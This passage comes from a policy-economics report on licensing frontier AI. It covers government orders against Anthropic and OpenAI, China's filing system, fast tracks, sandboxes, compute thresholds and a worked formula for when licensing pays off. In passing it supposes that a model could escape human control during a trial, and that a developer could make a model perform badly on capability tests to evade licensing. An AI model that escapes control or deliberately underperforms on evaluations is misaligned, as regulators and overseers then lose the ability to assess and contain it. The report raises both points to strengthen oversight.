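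Because the order took effect immediately, it was also broader in practice than its wording. A week's notice might have let Anthropic verify some customers and keep serving them. Transformer suspects that officials knew Anthropic would have to withdraw the models completely, in which case more notice would have defeated their purpose.

The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June order came from fear of the model or dislike of the company. The later restriction on OpenAI suggests that the fear was at least partly real. Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received a request, but this doesn't prove hostility, because Anthropic had reportedly refused a request first.

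The difference between 19 days and 13 doesn't measure the effect of the quarrel, because Anthropic spent part of its 19 days building a new filter, and officials may have handled the second case faster after learning from the first. Two cases are too few to separate these causes. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce", and an investor might have seen it the same way.

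### China's filing system

China's rules are public and apply to far more products. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. They exempt research and anything a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

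A company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews these and passes the application to the national regulator. Although this is called "filing", the company has to wait for the regulator to accept the filing before it launches the service, so the system works as a licence to release, much as pesticide registration does in America.

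In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements. A company needed at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions. Its model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Staff had to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find 96% of them acceptable. The document listed 31 risks, starting with political content that the state prohibits and including discrimination and breaches of privacy.

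These requirements take work, but a small company could meet them without a secure data centre or a large team of scientists. They mostly cover what a chatbot says, whereas the American tests cover what a model can help someone do, so the Chinese record is a poor guide to how long it would take to check a model for catastrophic dangers.

The 2023 rules set no deadline for a decision, and applicants usually have to allow several months. Baidu, China's largest search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on August 31. Regulation can't explain the whole wait, because Baidu was still improving the product and the new rules were in force for only the last 16 days. For most of that time Baidu, like Anthropic three years later, had no settled standard to meet.

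Several competitors opened their chatbots to the public at the same time as Baidu. One was Baichuan, a start-up founded that April, so the first approvals did not go only to established firms.

By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them during that year. Another 105 products needed only a simpler local registration because they were built on models that had already passed. These totals count products, many of them with a narrow purpose, so they overstate the number of companies competing with Baidu. The regulator's lists also leave out failed applications and companies that never applied, so, as with bank charters, they could miss most of the burden.

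Developers also kept publishing models that anyone can download. The Center for American Progress names DeepSeek and Moonshot among the developers of frontier models. Both were founded in 2023, the year the rules began, and both have released open models. The rules apply to services offered to the Chinese public, so a developer that only publishes a model for others to run faces fewer requirements.

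Foreign developers did much worse. Under the 2024 requirements, companies that built on someone else's model had to use one that had passed the Chinese process. The leading American chatbots have not passed it, although their makers have also chosen not to offer them in mainland China. So although Chinese start-ups had to satisfy the regulator, they didn't have to compete at home with the strongest foreign products.

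### What a few months and a different gate can tell us

China's experience disproves the strongest claim against licensing, that a compulsory review before release must stop new firms and open models, but it doesn't show that the review did little harm. AI investment was booming everywhere after 2022, and China might have had many more services without the rules. Comparing China with another country wouldn't settle this, because no country had comparable engineers and a comparable market but lacked China's filing system.

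The American evidence on entry is weaker still. Founders need years to build a laboratory, and only about six months have passed since the June 12 order. If investors have started to avoid new AI developers, the first sign would be fewer early funding rounds, and even that would be hard to interpret during a boom. A lack of visible harm by December 2026 is therefore very little evidence about the order's effect on entry.

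We can learn slightly more about entrenchment. Carpenter's familiarity advantage should be small when a regime is new. But by June 2026 Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, so the largest developers had a head start before the gatekeeping began. Anthropic was still subject to the order. Familiarity may have helped end the restrictions quickly, but we could check this only by watching an unfamiliar developer go through the same process.

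The demands of cooperation could also favour large firms. Anthropic has promised to provide the government with staff for each testing period, dedicated research teams and significant computing power. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft the scale for judging bypasses. Other developers are welcome to join, but a company with 50 employees would find it hard to match these commitments. If they became a condition of release, they would be the kind of fixed cost that Salop and Scheffman's successors warned about, even if every firm involved sincerely wanted safer models.

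A clear process can still be slow. Chinese applicants can read the requirements in advance but may wait months, while OpenAI waited 13 days in the United States, which had no written rules yet. That wait is a poor guide to later American releases, because officials were dealing with one famous model whose developer could send experts to Washington. A busy regulator with ten applications might take much longer. Published dates for each model's submission, end of testing and public release would give a much better estimate of delay than these first cases.

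## Evaluations of relief measures: fast tracks, sandboxes and size exemptions

To reduce the indirect costs of licensing, a government can review some applications faster, let firms try out products under relaxed rules, or exempt small firms. Regulators of drugs, reactors and finance have tried these measures, and each measure reduces safety or distorts business decisions.

### What drug fast tracks cut

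The FDA aims to finish a priority review about four months sooner than an ordinary one, and requires the same evidence for both. Breakthrough status, which Congress created in 2012 for drugs with promising early results, gives a company frequent advice from officials while it designs its trials. Accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, if the company promises to confirm the benefit later.

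Some companies can buy a faster review of their drugs. Congress rewards firms that develop drugs for neglected tropical diseases or rare childhood diseases with a voucher for one priority review, which they may sell. The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Drug Development*, reported prices from $67 million to $350 million. That is $17–88 million for each month saved. A small firm can raise money by selling its voucher, but only a company that expects very large sales would buy one. FDA staff must then put that company's drug ahead of others that patients may need more.

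Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, estimated that the FDA's breakthrough status shortened the late stages of clinical development by 23%, and found no difference in the drugs' later safety. This is encouraging because the company's own work got shorter, which a faster official decision can't achieve. However, the FDA gives the status to drugs that already look unusually effective, and such drugs may need only short trials even without it.

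Accelerated approval saves more time but leaves more doubt about whether the drugs help patients. Beaver and colleagues (2018) reviewed the FDA's first 25 years of accelerated approvals for cancer and found that companies had confirmed the benefit in 55% of 93 cases. Confirmation took a median of 3.4 years, which is roughly how much sooner patients could get those drugs. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013–2017 for more than five years. Later trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 cases, yet the FDA had made 29 of the approvals permanent. Companies had withdrawn ten.

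The AI equivalent would be to release a model after basic tests and finish the rest while people use it. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, so it could withdraw a disappointing model much faster than drug companies did. Fast withdrawal wouldn't help with an open-weight model, or with a catastrophe that happened before the tests were finished.

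### Do deadlines shorten the work or only the checking?

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and reduced some of its fees. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Reviews of applications to build and operate a reactor had averaged six years and cost $50–100 million in fees, according to Pielke.

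The NRC has finished two notable reviews since the Act. In May 2025 it approved a revised small reactor design from NuScale about 22 months after accepting the application, compared with about 41 months for NuScale's first design. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the scheduled 27.

Both reviews began before the Act passed, so the new rules can't explain all of the speed. The NRC's staff also already knew NuScale's design, which is an example of Carpenter's familiarity advantage. TerraPower's review was only for a construction permit, and the company will need a second licence to run the plant.

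Faster reviews may save less money than they appear to. Pielke calculates that an extra year of review before construction adds about $700 million to the cost of a $10 billion project, at an interest rate of 7%. That figure would be right if the company had already spent the whole $10 billion. If it has spent only $500 million by then, the extra year costs $35 million in interest.

The executive order also required the NRC to set clearer limits on design changes during construction. These limits could matter more than the deadline, since such changes probably added more to the cost of American reactors than waiting for permits did. But Congress hasn't written the limits into law, so a future president could remove them.

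The effect of a deadline on safety depends on why reviews were slow. In research summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly*, David Adelman and colleagues blame understaffed agencies and applicants' delays more than the rigour of environmental review. If they are right, a deadline without extra staff would mostly reduce the checking. Matt Bowen and Rama Ponangi instead suggest cutting back or dropping the parts of the environmental review that cover whether anyone needs the electricity and whether another kind of plant could supply it, neither of which affects whether the reactor is safe.

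An AI fast track could easily favor established developers, who would benefit most if it were open to models that resemble approved ones. If it were open to small developers instead, the regulator would spend the least time reviewing the firms it was least familiar with. Early advice on how to test a model, similar to what the FDA gives with breakthrough status, looks like a better way to help newcomers because it saves them time without lowering the standard for approval.

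### Did the British sandbox help firms or just pick good ones?

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm offers a new product under relaxed rules, usually to a limited number of customers. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, created the first one in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compared British financial start-ups before and after they entered the sandbox, which different groups did at different times. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

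Their earlier working paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), offers some evidence about the cause. Small and young firms gained most, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors, who would have known the least about the firms. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law. This fits Rogers's finding that knowing how to deal with a regulator is an advantage in itself.

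The regulator chose which firms to admit to the sandbox, and may have picked ones that would have done well anyway. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate this selection from the sandbox's own effect. They found that admitted firms did better than similar firms outside the sandbox, but no better than they had before entering. This suggests that the regulator mostly identified good firms rather than improving them.

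The two studies conflict on whether firms raised more money after entering the sandbox. Hellmann and colleagues compared fundraising by only 38 sandbox firms and 38 others, so they could easily have missed a 15% gain. Cornelli and colleagues can't rule out that firms applied just when they were ready to expand. Even if sandbox firms did raise more because of entry, some of the extra money may have come at the expense of firms that the regulator turned away.

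Hellmann and colleagues did find a benefit for other firms. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and existing ones raised more money. The sandbox may have helped by showing other firms what the regulator would accept. For example, a crowdfunding company agreed with the regulator that investors could qualify by completing short online tutorials and quizzes, and later companies could copy this. Alternatively, the sandbox may have attracted firms from industries that were already growing. Only 5% of the industries in the data had a sandbox firm, but those industries contained 51% of the high-growth start-ups.

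### Sandboxes for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to provide at least one AI sandbox. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The Act also limits the fines that small firms face outside the sandboxes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending several of these concessions to firms with up to 750 employees and adding a sandbox at EU level.

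These sandboxes are mainly for applications, such as software that reads medical scans or sorts job applicants. They may help a start-up that builds on someone else's model, but they do little for one that wants to train a frontier model.

US Senator Ted Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. There is no federal AI licence to waive, so companies in already regulated industries, such as medicine and finance, would be most likely to benefit.

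A sandbox would protect the public less well from a frontier model than from a payment app. If 1,000 people try a faulty payment app, at most 1,000 customers lose money, and the firm can set aside enough to repay them. Limiting a trial of an AI model to 1,000 vetted users would reduce misuse, but someone could still steal the model, or it could escape human control, and the harm could then reach people outside the trial. A sandbox for frontier models would therefore need strict security from the first day, which is one of the costs small developers can least afford.

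### Do exemptions for small firms increase entry?

The JOBS Act of 2012 made it easier for companies with revenue below $1 billion a year to sell shares to the public. They could submit draft documents to the SEC confidentially, sound out investors first, and put off the auditor's check under Section 404 for up to five years. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, estimated that the Act led to 21 more IPOs a year, a 25% increase, after allowing for market conditions.

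The increase was largest among companies with the most to lose from revealing their plans to competitors, such as drug developers. Confidentiality may therefore have mattered more than the cost of paperwork. *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017) found no fall in legal, accounting or underwriting fees, and found that companies using the exemption sold their shares at a larger discount, presumably because investors knew less about them.

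For AI, this suggests that a regulator could encourage applications by keeping them confidential until it reached a decision. But confidentiality would conflict with publishing what the regulator learns, and publishing helps later applicants. The regulator could compromise by publishing the test methods straight away and keeping the details of the model secret for longer.

A permanent exemption can stop firms from growing. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that many French firms stayed just below 50 employees, the size at which certain labour rules begin to apply. They estimated that these rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, close to the 2.6% tax on profits in the French innovation study, and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP.

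Only part of the 3.4% is due to the threshold itself. The figure falls to 1.3% if wages can adjust fully, so most of it comes from wages that don't fall when the rules make workers more expensive. Firms above the threshold would also bear the cost of the rules even if no firm were exempt.

The JOBS Act's concessions expire after five years even if a company stays small, so it has less reason to limit its growth than a French firm, which can avoid size-based rules indefinitely by staying below 50 employees. An AI law could also set a time limit, but small developers would then face the full cost of a licence after a few years, whether or not they had the revenue to pay for it.

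### Who counts as a frontier developer under state law?

The new state AI laws all use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments.

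Lawmakers added the revenue threshold to protect start-ups. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) first proposed $100 million, and the final law set it at $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally covered some smaller models made by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), New York removed that provision in March 2026 and adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds but adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

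None of these laws requires a licence, though the Illinois one comes closest because it requires a form of registration. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from January 2027 a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The American Enterprise Institute, which compared the three laws in October 2026, favours compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

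A badly placed threshold does limited harm when it only decides who writes a report, but it would matter much more if lawmakers reused it for stronger powers. In November 2026, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to build better AI. The governor-elect promised to work on the recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

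### Why a computing threshold goes out of date in two directions

Computation became the usual threshold because it was easy to track and roughly predicted what a model could do. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, training larger models took huge amounts of scarce computing power and energy, so regulators could see who was training them.

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. The US government first used a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, and in February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then.

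Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the computation used in training had grown more than fourfold a year and that methods had improved about as quickly. If methods improve fourfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

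Distillation makes the problem worse because it can give a small model many of a large one's abilities with a fraction of the computation. A firm can also get a powerful model with little computation by modifying one that someone else has published. SB 53 counts the computation used to train a model and to modify it later, but a firm is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that downloads a powerful model and trains away its safeguards would therefore normally be exempt.

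Moving the threshold can't solve both problems, because cheaper computing is a reason to raise it and better methods are a reason to lower it. California's legislature recognised the second problem when it passed SB 53. It wanted to spare small companies behind the frontier, but said that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The Center for Data Innovation recommends a definition that moves with the frontier and depends on dangerous capabilities. The EU partly does this by comparing a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. But the two criteria can conflict. Suppose the best model of 2026 can help a non-expert make a biological weapon. A start-up that matches it in 2028 will be behind the frontier, but its model will be just as useful to a terrorist. Being behind reduces the danger more in computer security, where defenders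 may have used newer models to fix the flaws that the older one can find.

### One start-up under three thresholds

A hypothetical start-up has $60 million in revenue and two general-purpose models. It trained a multilingual assistant with 2 × 10^26 operations, and tests show nothing dangerous. It made a smaller science assistant by distillation, with 3 × 10^25 operations, and tests show that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows which of the two models would need a licence under each of three possible rules.

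| A model needs a licence if | Multilingual assistant | Science assistant | When the firm finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training takes more than 10^26 operations | Yes | No | Before training |
| The developer's revenue is above $500 million | No | No | When last year's accounts are ready |
| Tests find a dangerous capability | No | Yes | During or after training |

A computing threshold can burden a harmless model trained with a lot of computing and miss a dangerous one trained with little. A revenue threshold would exempt a start-up with little revenue even if its model were dangerous. It would also exempt a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had nothing to sell yet. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) would cover that laboratory by basing the threshold on a company's annual spending on AI research or computing, but it would still miss a start-up that spends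 little. LawAI, a legal research institute, prefers computing thresholds to ones based on the developer for now, provided that regulators can update them easily.

Only the capability test classifies both models correctly, but the firm has to pay for the test before it knows whether it is exempt, and it can't tell investors in advance whether it will need a licence. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the thresholds every year, taking into account whether developers can know before training that the law covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computation and revenue do much better than capability by these criteria.

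The firm would also avoid each rule differently. To stay below a computing threshold, it can use more efficient methods and keep the dangerous capability. To avoid a rule based on capability, it must either make the model less dangerous, which is what the regulator wants, or make it perform badly on the tests, so the regulator would have to run some of the tests itself.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a low computing threshold for a cheap screening test and requiring a full licence only for models that fail it. Suppose 200 models exceed the threshold, screening costs $500,000 per model, and ten models then need licences costing $50 million each. The total is $600 million, compared with $10 billion if all 200 needed a licence. The government could pay the $100 million for screening. But the low threshold would also go out of date, and a screening test could miss dangers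 that a full review would find.

Whether an exemption is worthwhile depends on how much of the cost of licensing it removes and how much of the preventable risk it leaves unregulated. Suppose small developers would bear 40% of the total cost but account for only 5% of the risk that licensing could prevent. Exempting them leaves 60% of the cost and 95% of the efficacy, so the justifying probability falls by 37% (0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63). If cheaper training raises their share of the preventable risk to 50%, the same exemption increases the justifying probability by 20% (0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2).

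## Calculating how indirect costs raise the probability that would justify licensing

Exempting small developers can raise or lower the justifying probability by some percentage, but to calculate the probability itself we need amounts of money. If D is the direct cost of licensing and I is the indirect cost, the basic formula becomes

p* = (D + I) / ((1 − λ) × e × L)

where λ is leakage, the share of the regulated activity that moves to places the rule does not reach. Here e is the fraction of the risk that licensing would remove if nothing leaked, and L is still the avoided loss. The costs and the probability must cover the same period. Someone who compares one year of costs with ten years of risk will get a p* that is ten times too low.

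### A worked example

The numbers in this example illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. Suppose that over ten years L is $100 trillion (roughly what the world economy produces in one year), e is 10% and D is $1 billion. Then e × L is $10 trillion, so every $100 billion of cost adds one percentage point to p*.

| Indirect cost over ten years | p* with no leakage | p* if half the activity leaks |
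|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| $100 billion | About 1% | About 2% |
| $1 trillion | About 10% | About 20% |

A government that counted only direct costs would license AI if the chance of catastrophe was above one in 10,000. If it also counted $1 trillion of indirect costs, the chance would have to be above one in ten. Yet $1 trillion over ten years is about 0.1% of world output a year, a loss that economists would struggle to detect in national statistics.

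The result is just as sensitive to efficacy. If licensing removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, an indirect cost of $1 trillion raises p* to 100%, and licensing isn't worth having even if catastrophe is certain.

The second column assumes that the activity that leaks is as dangerous as the activity that stays. If the most reckless developers leave first, losing half the activity could remove much more than half the benefit of licensing. But a developer that trains its model abroad may still sell it at home, so domestic users lose less and I falls. Doubling p* is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of 50% leakage.

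### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a new generation of AI would bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, and licensing delays it once, by a month. Users lose a twelfth of a year's benefits, or about $83 billion, but lose nothing after that.

If every release is a month late, the loss recurs every year. Suppose the yearly benefit from AI grows by $600 billion a year, or $50 billion a month. Users who are always a month behind then receive $50 billion less each year, or $500 billion less over ten years. In the worked example, this permanent lag adds five percentage points to p*, compared with about 0.8 for the single postponement.

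Delay can also reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule slows them all by 12 months, the chance falls to 47%, because safety researchers have more time to learn. That slowdown alone would give e a value of 37%.

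The 37% is only an illustration, because the 75% used to calculate it comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, not from data. The 75% also applies to slower research, which a licence might not bring about. If a licence delayed public release but let a lab keep improving its model internally, it would impose much of the burden on users without slowing the dangerous work.

The timing of a pause also matters. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the beginning adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) while the lab waits, and reduces it by 0.20 afterwards. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases the total risk, because the lab is holding a more dangerous model while it waits and the later reduction is about the same as for an early pause. If this is right, a regulator that steps in only when a very capable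 model is nearly finished could increase the total risk.

### Counting each loss once

Suppose a start-up would have launched a medical model worth $10 billion a year to its users, but the cost of a licence makes it give up. An established laboratory launches an equally good model two years later, so users lose $20 billion. An analyst could mistakenly count this loss three times, as lost entry, as delay and as missing products. That would raise p* in the worked example by 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.2.

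To avoid this, we can compare what users would have each year with and without licensing, and treat lost entry as one cause of the difference. Lost entry adds a separate cost only if it has another effect, such as raising the price of products that remain on sale. Even then, most of a price increase is a transfer from buyers to sellers, not a loss to society.

The same approach prevents double counting when a developer moves abroad. If home users can still buy its model, the move belongs in λ and the model doesn't count as a missing product. The interest a developer pays while a finished model waits for approval could also be counted twice. It is a real cost to the developer, but an estimate of the profit lost by waiting may already include part of it.

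### Do fewer developers take fewer risks?

Entry barriers could change e as well as I. If developers cut corners because they fear losing a race, having fewer developers might make a catastrophe less likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known version of this argument.

In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, h, measures how much the teams hate losing to each other, from 0 if they don't care to 1 if a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

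Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × h more than losing, so the team gains ε × s × h / μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and it would now win less safely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when s = μ / (h × n), so

probability of disaster = 1 − μ / (h × n)

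if μ is less than h × n, and zero otherwise. With μ and h both equal to 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. A licence that kept out three of the five would remove 37.5% of the risk before the regulator had tested a single model.

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. When h is 0.5 and μ is 5, capability matters much more than risk-taking, and the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

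The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, that each team chooses its safety level only once, and that nobody enforces a minimum standard. The last assumption matters most for licensing. If a regulator can enforce a high minimum, competition can't push safety below it, and keeping firms out adds little safety. An analyst who adds the full benefit of the tests to the full benefit of having fewer firms will therefore overestimate e.

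*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that having more firms increases the risk, because the industry puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. But when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make the outcome safer. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model also offers a reason other than capture for AI companies to ask for regulation. A company may want to be more careful but be unable to do so unless its rivals face the same rule.

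Gan's model lets us compare the effect of having fewer labs with the effect of limiting how fast they work.

| Labs and rules | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction from three racing labs |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 81% | None (the risk is higher) |
| Three racing labs | 75% | – |
| Two racing labs | 53% | 29% |
| Three labs under the best common limit on research | 6% | 92% |

Keeping out a fifth lab does not reduce racing in this model, because four labs already race as fast as they can. Entry barriers mostly keep out newcomers and leave the leaders alone, so they would probably reduce racing less than one would expect from simply counting firms. The 92% comes from a limit that stretches the 18 months to 69, which is far more drastic than any licence covered by the evidence from other industries.

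Rivals may also restrain each other without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, each prefers to slow down as long as the other does. Hiding progress makes this restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy, largely because the teams in their model can't respond to each other. On this point, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic, because frontier developers watch each other closely and revise their plans often. Their model suggests that a regulator could reduce racing by verifying and reporting each developer's progress.

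Unequal delays might increase risk-taking. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants in a game have much less to lose than a company does, but if the result also holds for companies, a newcomer delayed by a slow review might take more risks with its next model.

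### Concentrated power and shared faults

Having fewer developers also creates dangers. A company whose models were far better than anyone else's could gain economic and political power that nobody could check. The regulator might become reluctant to restrain the company because the government would depend on the company's models. Competitors are a safeguard because customers and officials can turn to them instead.

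Relying on a few similar systems is a separate danger. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives the example of banks and hospitals that use the same few AI systems, where a single fault could disrupt all of them at once. In the paper's model, similarity also makes firms more likely to release too early. If two firms' systems are alike and one is safe, the other probably is too, so each firm expects to face a competitor and has more to gain by reaching customers first. A licence that made one company's methods the standard could therefore increase the pressure to rush.

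Choi and colleagues find that competition can also make firms delay release. When tests before release are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. They assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after release, so their model is more relevant to ordinary accidents than to a catastrophe.

The following stipulated example combines these effects. Without licensing, the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 10%.

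| Effect of licensing | Change in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) | e after including this effect |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's tests stop dangerous models | −1.0 | 10% |
| Fewer developers race | −0.5 | 15% |
| One company gains too much power | +0.4 | 11% |
| One fault affects many users at once | +0.3 | 8% |

If the last two effects added more than 1.5 points, e would be negative and licensing would increase the total risk.

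Testing removes less risk when the original risk is smaller, but concentration may add just as much. If the chance of catastrophe without licensing were 1%, the tests might remove only 0.1 percentage points, while concentration might still add 0.7. It is then better to count the added danger as a cost. With L at $100 trillion, each added 0.1 percentage points of risk costs $100 billion, so even a slight increase in the danger of concentrated power could matter as much as all the delay and lost entry in the middle row of the first example's table.

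### How much growth is worth how much risk?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly society should adopt a technology whose dangers it can learn about over time. They find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as society learns. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption, because a mistake would do more harm.

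This supports counting some of the delay as a benefit, since society learns while it waits. But a licence isn't the only way to slow adoption. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* says the model supports a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Both would leave new firms free to train models, though the tax would make entry more expensive.

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

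In a simplified calculation, suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of well-being, and AI would make everyone a hundred times richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the gain is ln 100, or 4.6 units, and people should accept a risk of death of up to 4.6 / (6 + 4.6), or 43%. If well-being levels off faster, so that it equals 7 − 1/income (with today's income set at 1), even unlimited wealth would add at most one unit, and the highest acceptable risk is 1/7, or 14%.

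Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. So a licensing rule that delays a model by a month could do far more harm if the model discovers medicines than if it makes rich people slightly richer, even if the two benefits have the same value in dollars.

In a summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) adds that the economy would keep growing without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. The indirect cost of licensing should likewise be measured against the growth we would get anyway.

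Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), uses the value that American policymakers place on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Most versions of his model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

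These figures imply a much larger L than $100 trillion. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion. With e at 10% and an indirect cost of $1 trillion, raising L to that amount lowers p* from about 10% to 0.3%. The choice of L therefore matters as much as any estimate of indirect costs in the earlier industries. But Jones's spending figures don't support licensing in particular, because the same money might reduce the risk more if governments spent it on safety research.

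Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19. The country has therefore accepted costs on this scale before, but that doesn't mean the response was worth the money, and the danger from Covid was far easier to measure than the danger from AI.

### The people who die waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that delay is expensive. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure most diseases and even ageing. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as

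(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life instead, the limit falls to 33%.

Licensing usually delays a launch rather than preventing it, and Bostrom's assumptions weigh much less against a short delay than against never launching. With 40 years left on average, a person's chance of dying in any given month is about 0.2%. A month of testing is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.2% of its current value. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and licensing removes a tenth of it, the chance of a safe launch rises from 90% to 91%, which is enough to justify a wait of about five months.

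Bostrom also calculates that a pause of months or a few years is often worthwhile once the technology exists, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the finished system. He would rather delay at that stage than slow earlier research. This supports requiring a licence to release a system more than requiring one to train it. He finds that very slow safety progress is usually a reason to launch sooner, since waiting achieves little, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

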